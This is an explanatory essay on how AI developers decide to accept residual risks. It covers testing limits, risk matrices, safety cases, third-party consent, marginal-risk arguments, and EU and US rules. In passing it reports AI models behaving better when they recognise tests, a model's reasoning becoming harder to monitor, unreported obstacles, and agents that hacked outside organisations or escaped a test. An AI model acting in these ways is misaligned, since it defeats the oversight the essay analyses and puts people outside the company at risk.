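Some models behave better when they recognise a test, as GPT-6 Astra may have done. Suppose the company's model recognised 400 of the 1,000 tests and refused those requests because it did. The other 600 refusals would support an upper limit of 0.5%, or 50,000 letters a year. But the company would rarely know how many tests the model had recognised.

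Running more tests of the same kind would not help much. If the model recognises all of them as tests, it could pass a million and still fail at any rate in real use. The company would learn more by making its tests harder to recognise, or by checking real conversations after a limited release.

### Harm depends on use

Suppose fraudsters get 30,000 letters from the model and send half of them, each to 1,000 people. The total loss is £6 million if one recipient in 5,000 loses £2,000, and £60 million if one in 500 does. Testing the model cannot show which figure is right, because the loss rate depends on the recipients and their banks. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating and regulating AI risk, argues more generally that a model's risk can change with the conditions of its use.

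Test requests may also differ from real ones. Kaur compared two common sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user messages and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Because the real messages came mainly from ordinary use, this finding matters most for accidental harm to ordinary users and doesn't show how well the tests represent requests from fraudsters.

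### What is wrong with risk matrices?

A company without good figures might rate its risks in words, using a matrix like the American military's. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) argues that such matrices can give the same rating to very different risks and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. It also argues that the ratings are a poor guide to safety spending, and that they depend on subjective judgments, so two people may rate the same risks in opposite ways.

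A risk matrix can easily rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one. Suppose a matrix counts a yearly chance of 10% or more, or a loss of £1 million or more, as high. A risk with neither is green, and a risk with one of them is amber. A 9% chance of losing £900,000 is then green, with an expected loss of £81,000 a year, while an 11% chance of losing £100,000 is amber, with an expected loss of only £11,000.

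Cox showed that risk matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when more frequent risks are less severe. AI models' failures fit this pattern quite well, since flattery is common and help with a biological weapon is presumably very rare.

Risk matrices remain popular because they are simple and need little data, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021). Numbers can also mislead if they make a guess look precise. Cox sensibly recommends using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgments behind them. An AI company could use a matrix to decide how senior the person accepting the risk must be, but give that person the estimated failure rate and its upper limit as well as the matrix colour.

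### Setting a limit

A measurement helps someone decide whether to accept a risk only if there is a limit to compare it with. Ziosi and colleagues point out that American aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which leave out much of what determines the risk, such as how many people want to misuse the model. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to justify how strong a safeguard should be, because the safeguard is not tied to a specific way harm could happen.

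A developer could instead start from the harm it would tolerate and work backwards. *CENTRY* proposes a "risk budget", which sets a limit for each part of an AI system. Suppose the company will tolerate 100 scam letters a year from 10 million requests:

| Assumption about the two filters | Failure rate the model can have | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| There are no filters | 0.001% | About 300,000 |
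| They miss the same 1% of letters | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| Their errors are independent | 10% | About 30 |

The assumption about the filters changes the amount of testing by a factor of 10,000. A person deciding whether to accept the risk would not know how much the result depended on that assumption if they read only that the model passed its tests.

### Many small risks

A model's weaknesses need to be judged together, like the Osprey's unresolved hazards. If a model has 20 unrelated weaknesses, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in a year, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' policies focus on accepting individual risks and often give no method for judging the total.

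Correlation between errors changes the combined failure rate. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one step fails is 9.75%, and the chance that both fail is 0.25%. With the correlation found in the experiment, the first figure falls to 8.33% and the second rises to 1.67%. The correlation therefore lowers the risk if any single failure does harm, but raises it if the second step is there to catch the first one's mistakes.

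Some risks also can't be measured in the same unit. Ziosi and colleagues list economic loss, physical injury, loss of trust and violations of rights, and ask whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends reporting the highest risk level found, so that many mild results can't hide a serious one. But a model with 20 moderate risks would then get the same rating as a model with one moderate risk. A company could use the highest level to decide whether to stop the release, and then add up the risks that share a unit, such as money lost to fraud.

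In traditional risk management, an organisation can sometimes offset a new risk by reducing another. For AI models, this would be fair only if the reduction benefited the people who bear the new risk. For example, making a model better at refusing to discuss weapons does not help a pensioner who receives a scam letter.

### Safety cases

By the rule of three, an aircraft maker would need three billion flight hours without a failure to demonstrate the aviation limit by testing alone. Feakins and colleagues explain that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that testing is one part of the argument. A safety case should set out that whole argument. They think researchers who write safety cases for AI rely too heavily on not having found problems in a finished model.

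They propose analysing a residual risk in three steps, and use dangerous knowledge about weapons as their example:

1. Identify where the danger comes from and whether the developer can remove it. A model learns about weapons from its training data, which is too large to clean completely.
2. Choose a measure to reduce it, and state its weaknesses. Training with human feedback teaches the model to refuse, but not reliably.
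3. Add a measure for what the previous one misses. Here it is deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before answering.

The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or pay for more work. For the scam letters, the first step would establish that a model able to write ordinary business letters can probably imitate a bank. The second would cover refusal training and the jailbreak that gets past it, and the third would cover the two filters. The risk owner would then know why each safeguard is there and what it is supposed to catch.

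However, the three steps do not measure the remaining risk, and the example includes no figure for it. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for AI. A developer could complete all three steps and still not know whether the filters let through ten letters or 1,000.

Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI. Engineers designed safety cases for mature systems, and an argument about known dangers can create false confidence about unknown ones. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Feakins and colleagues, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because writing a case for safety makes people reason worse. A good safety case would include the evidence against release, but a team that wants to launch has little reason to look for it. Whoever accepts the risk could ask a separate team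 to write the case against release.

### Can anyone responsibly accept such a risk?

There is a serious argument that the rarest and worst failures cannot be measured well enough to accept. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no clear consensus on how to assess the likelihood of intolerable outcomes. More testing may not help. Kaur considers a decision-maker who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially considers two possible failure rates equally likely. That person would need 915 tests without a failure to accept that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, and 92,097 to accept that it is 0.005% rather than 0.01%. Kaur concludes that below some rate, developers should stop enlarging their tests and look for other kinds of evidence.

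One reply is to add a safety margin to the estimate. The company would plan for 30,000 scam letters rather than zero, and would assume its filters miss the same letters. EU guidance already calls for such margins, but Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave them out. A margin works well when the error has a known range, as it does for the filters. Any margin is a guess when nobody knows whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

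Staged release can provide evidence that testing can't provide. If the company lets a small group of vetted customers use the model and finds no failures in 100,000 relevant requests, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to 0.003%. But if the true rate is 0.3%, those customers will experience about 300 failures. They are also unlikely to include fraudsters, so the result would mostly concern accidents.

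The company must also look for failures itself, because a lack of complaints is weak evidence that failures are rare. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers in a trial looked for side effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators advise companies not to use voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

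Whoever accepts the risk can also set conditions that reopen the decision. Suppose the company accepts the jailbreak at a success rate of 0.2% and reruns it 1,000 times a week, expecting about two successes. If it reopens the decision whenever a week has seven or more, it would have a false alarm about once in four years. If the rate rose to 1%, the company would have an 87% chance of noticing in any one week. This test would miss new jailbreaks, so somebody would still have to search for them.

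These replies are convincing for scam letters, because the harm builds up gradually and the company can measure much of it and restrict the model if the figures get worse. The replies are much weaker when one success could kill thousands of people, because the first failure that makes the company reconsider might be the catastrophe. Whoever accepts that risk needs good evidence that the model can't give much help, or that dangerous people can't get access to it. Without either, tests that found no failures are not a sufficient reason to release the model.

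## Can a developer accept a risk that falls on other people?

When a company releases a model that will sometimes write scam letters, one of its executives accepts the risk, but the people who lose money are pensioners, many of whom will never have used the model. NIST expects a risk owner to bear the loss, but here the company may lose only some goodwill. Measuring the risk more accurately cannot settle whether the executive was entitled to accept the pensioners' share of it as well as the company's.

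In *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (2007), the Swedish philosophers Hélène Hermansson and Sven Ove Hansson distinguish between those who decide on a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. A patient who chooses a defibrillator has all three roles. At an AI company, the chief executive decides and benefits, while the pensioner may only be exposed. Hermansson and Hansson ask, among other things, whether the decision-maker gains from other people's exposure. Anthropic's leaders clearly do. The company raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should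 police itself at all.

### Does acceptance need consent?

An executive cannot accept a risk on behalf of strangers, however carefully the company has measured it. A surgeon likewise needs a patient's consent even for an operation that will almost certainly help, because the patient will suffer if it goes wrong. Users arguably consent when they agree to the terms of service, although few of them know which failures the developer left unfixed. People who have never used the model have not agreed to anything. The day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety released a statement about the risks the company was taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it, but signing did not allow them to refuse those risks.

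Taken strictly, this argument would forbid almost everything people do. Anyone who drives to the shops puts pedestrians at slight risk and could never get consent from all of them. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates someone's rights. A fixed cut-off works badly for a product that affects everybody, because small risks to each person add up. If an AI model gave each of eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths.

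Hansson offers a better test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians can reasonably accept the risk from traffic because they also ride in vehicles, receive deliveries and may need an ambulance, and because all drivers must obey the same speed limits.

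Hansson's test is stricter than the one in Anthropic's February 2026 policy, under which the company weighs the risks of its models against their benefits "to the world". A model could pass Anthropic's test if some people gained enough, even if others only lost. Under Hansson's test, the company would have to show that the pensioner gains too.

A developer might be able to accept the risk from scam letters, because the pensioner may also use an AI model to check a suspicious letter, and his bank may refund what he loses. A risk of catastrophe is much harder to defend in this way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which would benefit nearly everyone. But nobody has asked these people, and some of them might prefer to wait longer for the cures if that lowered the risk.

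Hansson also argued against simply copying medicine's rule, in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006). A patient who refuses an operation stops only that operation, but if everyone exposed to a technology had a veto, one person could stop it for everyone. He thought it more important for the public to take part early, while plans can still change, than to accept or reject a finished proposal.

I think the demand for individual consent therefore fails as a general rule.

 

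Hansson's own test, though, needs somebody to judge whether the arrangement is fair, and a developer is badly placed to judge its own case.

### Substitutes for consent

The American military requires a users' representative to agree to the worst risks. An AI company could ask a panel of customers to do the same, but customers benefit from the model and might accept a risk that falls mainly on others. The panel would therefore also need members who aren't customers, such as someone from a pensioners' charity when the risk is fraud.

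A regulator can set a limit on the public's behalf. The HSE's guideline for members of the public covers people who have never heard of the factory near them, and voters can replace the government that oversees the regulator. Anthropic itself wrote in February 2026 that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, which would take the final judgment away from chief executives. However, a national regulator answers only to its own country's citizens, and a model released in one country can harm people in others.

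Compensation can make a risk fairer even when the people exposed to it haven't agreed to it. It works reasonably well for money lost to fraud, if the victim can show which model wrote the fraudulent letter, but it cannot bring back someone who has died.

Liability forces a company to compensate people it has harmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. This rule would encourage developers to fix what they reasonably can. But some risk remains even after a developer has taken reasonable care, so people harmed by a properly accepted risk might get nothing. Under strict liability, the company would have to compensate them whether or not it was at fault.

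Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability alone is not enough, and Mowshowitz adds that the incentives are misaligned. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, an expected loss of $10 billion. A company worth $1.5 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1.5 billion. Liability would give it no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the whole risk, even though the safeguard would save society an expected $10 billion.

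### The risk that other models already pose

A developer can also argue from marginal risk, the risk its release adds to what people already face. If a rival's model already helps people make weapons, anyone this developer turns away can use that model instead. The release then adds little risk for the public to consent to.

OpenAI allows for the argument in its *Preparedness Framework*. It must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with a High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements in that area, on three conditions:

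1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The second condition matters because outsiders can dispute a decision they know about. The third stops OpenAI from matching the most careless company but sets no minimum. If the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could keep only slightly better ones, as long as it judged the first condition still met.

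OpenAI can also take rivals into account without meeting these conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it routinely considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A competitor's carelessness could therefore influence an ordinary release without OpenAI acknowledging it publicly. But OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical danger compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021, so OpenAI cannot rate a new model below that threshold merely because its rivals' models have become equally dangerous.

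Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument, its Risk Report must cover four further matters:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected the risk assessment
- any benefits of keeping its models available or developing better ones
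- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the argument plays "a major role" in the decision. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the role is major, and the two executives who would otherwise approve the report alone could avoid this check by treating the role as minor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, liked that the August 2026 report covered both absolute and marginal risk, but noted that the Trust had not used its power to request an outside review.

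Anthropic has given competitors' behaviour a larger role in its safety policy over time. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version allowed this if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic's baseline commitments have been weaker, and it will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

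Some people had not expected the company to use such exceptions. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the policy bound them to a mast. Karnofsky replied that his own writing on such commitments had generally discussed escape clauses.

### Five developers with the same weakness

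Suppose 100 people a year try to get a chatbot's help with a weapon. Five companies release models one after another, and each model has a jailbreak that works for half the people who try it. Anyone who fails with one model tries the next, with the same chance of success.

| Models available | People who get help | Added by the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 75 | 25 |
| 3 | 88 | 13 |
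| 4 | 94 | 6 |
| 5 | 97 | 3 |

The fifth company can honestly report that its model adds only three people. By then the first company can make the same claim, because 94 people would still get help if it withdrew its model. Its marginal risk has fallen from 50 people to three, though it has not improved its safeguards. Each of the five companies can now report a marginal risk of about three people, for a total of 16. No company's figure includes the other 81 people who get help.

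Lord Justice James rejected similar reasoning in *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), an English case about an obstructed right of way. He imagined a hundred people each leaving a wheelbarrow on a path. One wheelbarrow might inconvenience nobody, but none of the hundred could defend himself by saying his own wheelbarrow did no damage.

The figures in the table depend on people being able to switch models, which doesn't matter when a model causes a disaster on its own initiative. If five models each have an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9%, and withdrawing one model lowers that chance by almost one percentage point. A developer therefore cannot excuse the risk from its own model on the grounds that rival models exist.

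For misuse, the marginal-risk argument can succeed if the rival's model is equally useful to an attacker and will stay available whatever the developer does. The clearest case is a model that anyone can already download, because nobody can recall every copy. A rival that runs its model on its own servers could still fix the jailbreak, so the risk from its model is easier to avoid.

### Would one developer's restraint help?

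The same table supports the reply that one developer achieves little by holding back. A company that fixed its jailbreak would reduce the total only from 97 people to 94, and might lose customers to less careful rivals. Anthropic adds that a careful company that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research. Amodei goes further and argues that Anthropic can set a good example and so make the total risk lower than if the company did not exist.

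Those arguments are hard to reconcile. Amodei says rivals become interested in a safety practice after job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic, and he calls such effects very strong. If rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, they may copy its exceptions too. GovAI worried that other companies would use the 2026 policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. An estimate of marginal risk should therefore include how rivals will respond. In the example, if one company fixes its jailbreak and two others follow, the total falls to 75, a reduction seven times as large as the first company achieves alone.

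A company's example can also make matters worse. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts that a company in second place could do this to some extent, but thinks the leading company has more influence.

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to an announcement by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. These benefits do not depend on rivals also delaying, because a stolen or misaligned Anthropic model would add to the danger whatever other companies did.

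Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so doing it would probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and would resume it, slowly, only if negotiations failed. Amodei's case requires evidence that rivals would carry on regardless and that the world is safer with Anthropic in the race, while Lifland's plan makes sense only if there is a reasonable chance that China would respond.

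In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. But Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise may seldom apply.

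## What must developers record, and what should they publish?

Anthropic can rewrite its promise to delay a dangerous model, because it wrote the promise itself. Companies have less freedom under the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that requires those offering the most advanced models in Europe to assess and reduce the risks. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, under which a company has to explain to regulators why it considers a model's worst risks acceptable. The company does not have to name whoever accepted those risks, and it can leave out most ordinary failures and publish only a summary. American state laws require less than these EU rules.

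### The EU Code of Practice, measure by measure

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks from the abilities of the most advanced models.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model with a jailbreak that gets help with a biological weapon once in 500 attempts. Under Measure 4.1, the developer must already have criteria for deciding whether such a risk is acceptable. These are normally measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk.

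The developer then applies the criteria with a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that testers failed to bring out its full ability, or that attackers get round the safeguards. In this case, the developer might assume that a skilled attacker could improve the jailbreak to one success in 50. But the Code sets no figure for the margin or the acceptable risk.

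Developers must set tiers for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework had no tiers for manipulation in May 2026, so it appears to fall short of this requirement.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk, but argues that choosing it in advance stops them from adjusting it to suit a launch. That seems too optimistic, because a company can revise its criteria later if it records how and why and sends the new version to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Office could at least see that the company had changed a limit just before a release.

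Measure 4.2 allows further development, internal use or release only if the developer has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, the developer must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The American military lets a sufficiently senior official accept a High risk. Under the Code, no executive can accept a risk that fails the company's criteria, so one who wanted to release the model would have to argue that the risk met them.

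That argument goes into a Model Report, which the developer writes for the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires the report to include:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold
- how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision

For the jailbreak, one such condition might be someone posting a version that works every time. These requirements cover most of what an acceptance record needs. A US federal authorization need not include the signing official's reasons, and a Model Report gives reasons but need not be signed.

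The report must also describe the safeguards' limitations, so the jailbreak belongs there. Measure 7.5 covers changes that affect how well safeguards work, and one of its examples is a chain of thought that is harder for people to read. If OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra in the EU, it should therefore have told the AI Office about the decline in monitorability.

Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. A serious incident, a near miss or one of the conditions the developer listed could do this. When the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. After an outside event, such as the publication of a better jailbreak, it only has to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time". It must also update the reports on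 its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when it will replace the model within a month.

Measure 7.7 gives the AI Office access to the report by the day of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith can take up to another 15 business days to provide the full report, but it must immediately give its reasons for proceeding with the release. This order is sensible because a regulator can wait for test logs more easily than for the explanation. But the Office does not have to approve the report before release, so the company alone still accepts the risk.

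Measure 8.1 requires the company to assign responsibility for managing the risks. The Code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Owning the risk, which means managing it and responding to incidents | Executives who run research or products |
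| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assuring the board that the process is adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit |

The second row would worry a federal security official, because NIST bars a system's owner from accepting its risk. The Code lets the head of product own a model's risk and also be responsible for selling the model. The chief risk officer is meant to act as a check, but the Code doesn't give the officer the power to stop a release.

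### Named individuals and ordinary failures

None of these measures requires a company to name an individual. Measure 8.1 deals with jobs and committees, and its list of responsibilities does not include accepting a risk. A company could arguably satisfy the last part of Measure 7.2 by writing that its leadership decided to proceed after hearing from its safety advisers.

Measure 10.1 comes closer to requiring a record of each acceptance. Companies must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management so that they can show the AI Office that they have followed the Code. But they need not keep this information in one place and may compile it when the Office asks. A record assembled after an accident is less reliable than one signed beforehand. NASA's officials could not agree three years later on why they had needed the 1983 waiver, even though they had the document.

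The Code mostly doesn't cover ordinary failures. A systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be capable of spreading widely. Scam letters probably wouldn't meet the first condition, since much older models can write them. But companies must also consider risks to public mental health, privacy and fundamental rights, so handling conversations about suicide badly might count as a systemic risk if enough people used the model. The Code lists hallucination only as a possible source of systemic risk.

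If a company reasonably decides that a failure is not systemic, its Model Report does not have to include a justification for leaving the failure unfixed. This exemption would cover most of the regressions in recent system cards.

The public is entitled to much less information than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, a company publishes a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment in general terms, but Measure 10.2 does not mention the reasons for proceeding. CSET criticised this limited disclosure because it reduces public scrutiny.

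### Who has signed, and what regulators have done

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which said in 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies that have not signed must still obey the AI Act if they offer models in the EU, but they must show that they comply in another way. For companies that sign, the European Commission (2025) promised to concentrate on whether they follow the Code.

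The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have another year to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

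The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

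In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked into outside organisations during testing (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Both companies had already voluntarily provided documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

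The investigation may depend on whether the Act covers unreleased models. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers testing. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the obligations begin with a model's main training run and last until its retirement. If the lawyers are right, a company that signed the Code would still have promised to stop developing a model with unacceptable risks, but the Commission might struggle to enforce that promise.

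Soares also said that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. A regulator that relies on companies' own reports may not learn about every failure.

The topics Virkkunen described mostly concern safeguards. She did not mention asking who had accepted a particular risk, though the AI Office may already have the reasons for accepting it in the Model Reports. If so, it could test Measure 7.2 with little effort by picking one known jailbreak from each report and asking the company who decided it was acceptable.

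### High-risk systems under Article 9

The AI Act has a separate rule on remaining risk for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Article 9 requires the provider to find the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep reviewing them throughout the system's life. The remaining risk from each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the total.

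A company selling a recruitment tool might find that the tool ranks people with career gaps too low. Article 9 requires the company first to remove or reduce the problem through design, as far as technically feasible. For what it cannot remove, it must add controls where appropriate, such as having a person review low-ranked applications. It must also give employers the information they need to use the tool safely. The order is almost the same as for medical devices, with a warning in the manual last in both.

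Article 9 therefore covers ordinary failures, but only in high-risk systems. It usually wouldn't cover a general chatbot that flatters its users. Article 9 also doesn't specify who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must document its risk management, but it doesn't have to give the name or rank of whoever made that decision.

Companies selling systems such as recruitment tools originally had until August 2026 to comply, and those building high-risk AI into regulated products, such as medical devices, had until August 2027. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the EU has since postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. No company has to meet Article 9's standard for residual risk until December 2027.

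### American laws and NIST's voluntary framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review whether their safeguards are adequate when deciding to release a model. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, so scam letters again fall outside the definition.

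SB 53 does not require a developer to justify accepting the remaining risk of a particular model or to identify who accepted it. But it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. California's attorney general could therefore seek a penalty if a company published dishonest reasons for accepting that risk.

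New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the state legislature passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court would have made the final decision on whether a risk was acceptable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and made the law much more like California's, though with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. As in California, the developer decides how much catastrophic risk to accept and must describe its process.

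NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary but covers any kind of AI failure. Manage 1.4 recommends that organisations document unmitigated risks to businesses that acquire an AI system and to the people who use it. A developer following it would record Astra's unreported obstacles as well as its skill at cyberattacks. The recommendation does not cover risks to anyone else, such as the pensioner who receives a scam letter. The framework also makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk, but does not call for a signature on each one.

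| Rule | Must the developer give reasons for accepting the risk? | Must it name the accepter? | Does it cover ordinary failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, to the AI Office | No | Mostly no |
| AI Act, Article 9 | It must judge the remaining risk acceptable and document its risk management | No | Yes, in high-risk systems |
| California's SB 53 | No, but it must summarise its risk assessment | No | No |
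| New York's RAISE Act | No, but it must describe its process | No | No |
| NIST's AI framework (voluntary) | No, but it should document the remaining risk | No | Yes |

In September 2026 six companies, including Meta, signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They could check whether somebody had signed to accept the risk of each known weakness, but only if the company's internal standards required a signature.

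Three proposals in Congress, none of them law, would each change who accepts the risk by letting the federal government block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before the release of an advanced model, so a chief executive could no longer accept the risk alone.

### Should the public see the accepter and the reason?

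A regulator that reads every Model Report could do much of the checking for the public, but the AI Office answers to Europeans and has a small staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Outsiders also find mistakes that a company's own reviewers miss, as METR did in Anthropic's February Risk Report. A business that builds on a model needs to know why the developer left a flaw unfixed to decide whether the same reason applies to its own customers.

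The main objection to publishing known failures is that it would help attackers. Security researchers have argued about this for decades, and their evidence supports both sides. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) examined attacks on 11 million computers and identified 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them, for an average of 312 days. Secrecy had not protected those victims, but after disclosure the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

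Disclosure also prompts companies to fix flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that a software company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once the flaw was public. Researchers who find a flaw therefore usually tell the company first and publish after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. In 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after reporting a flaw, which company and product were affected and when the deadline would expire. It left out the technical details, so the public could see who was responsible for a fix without learning how to exploit the flaw.

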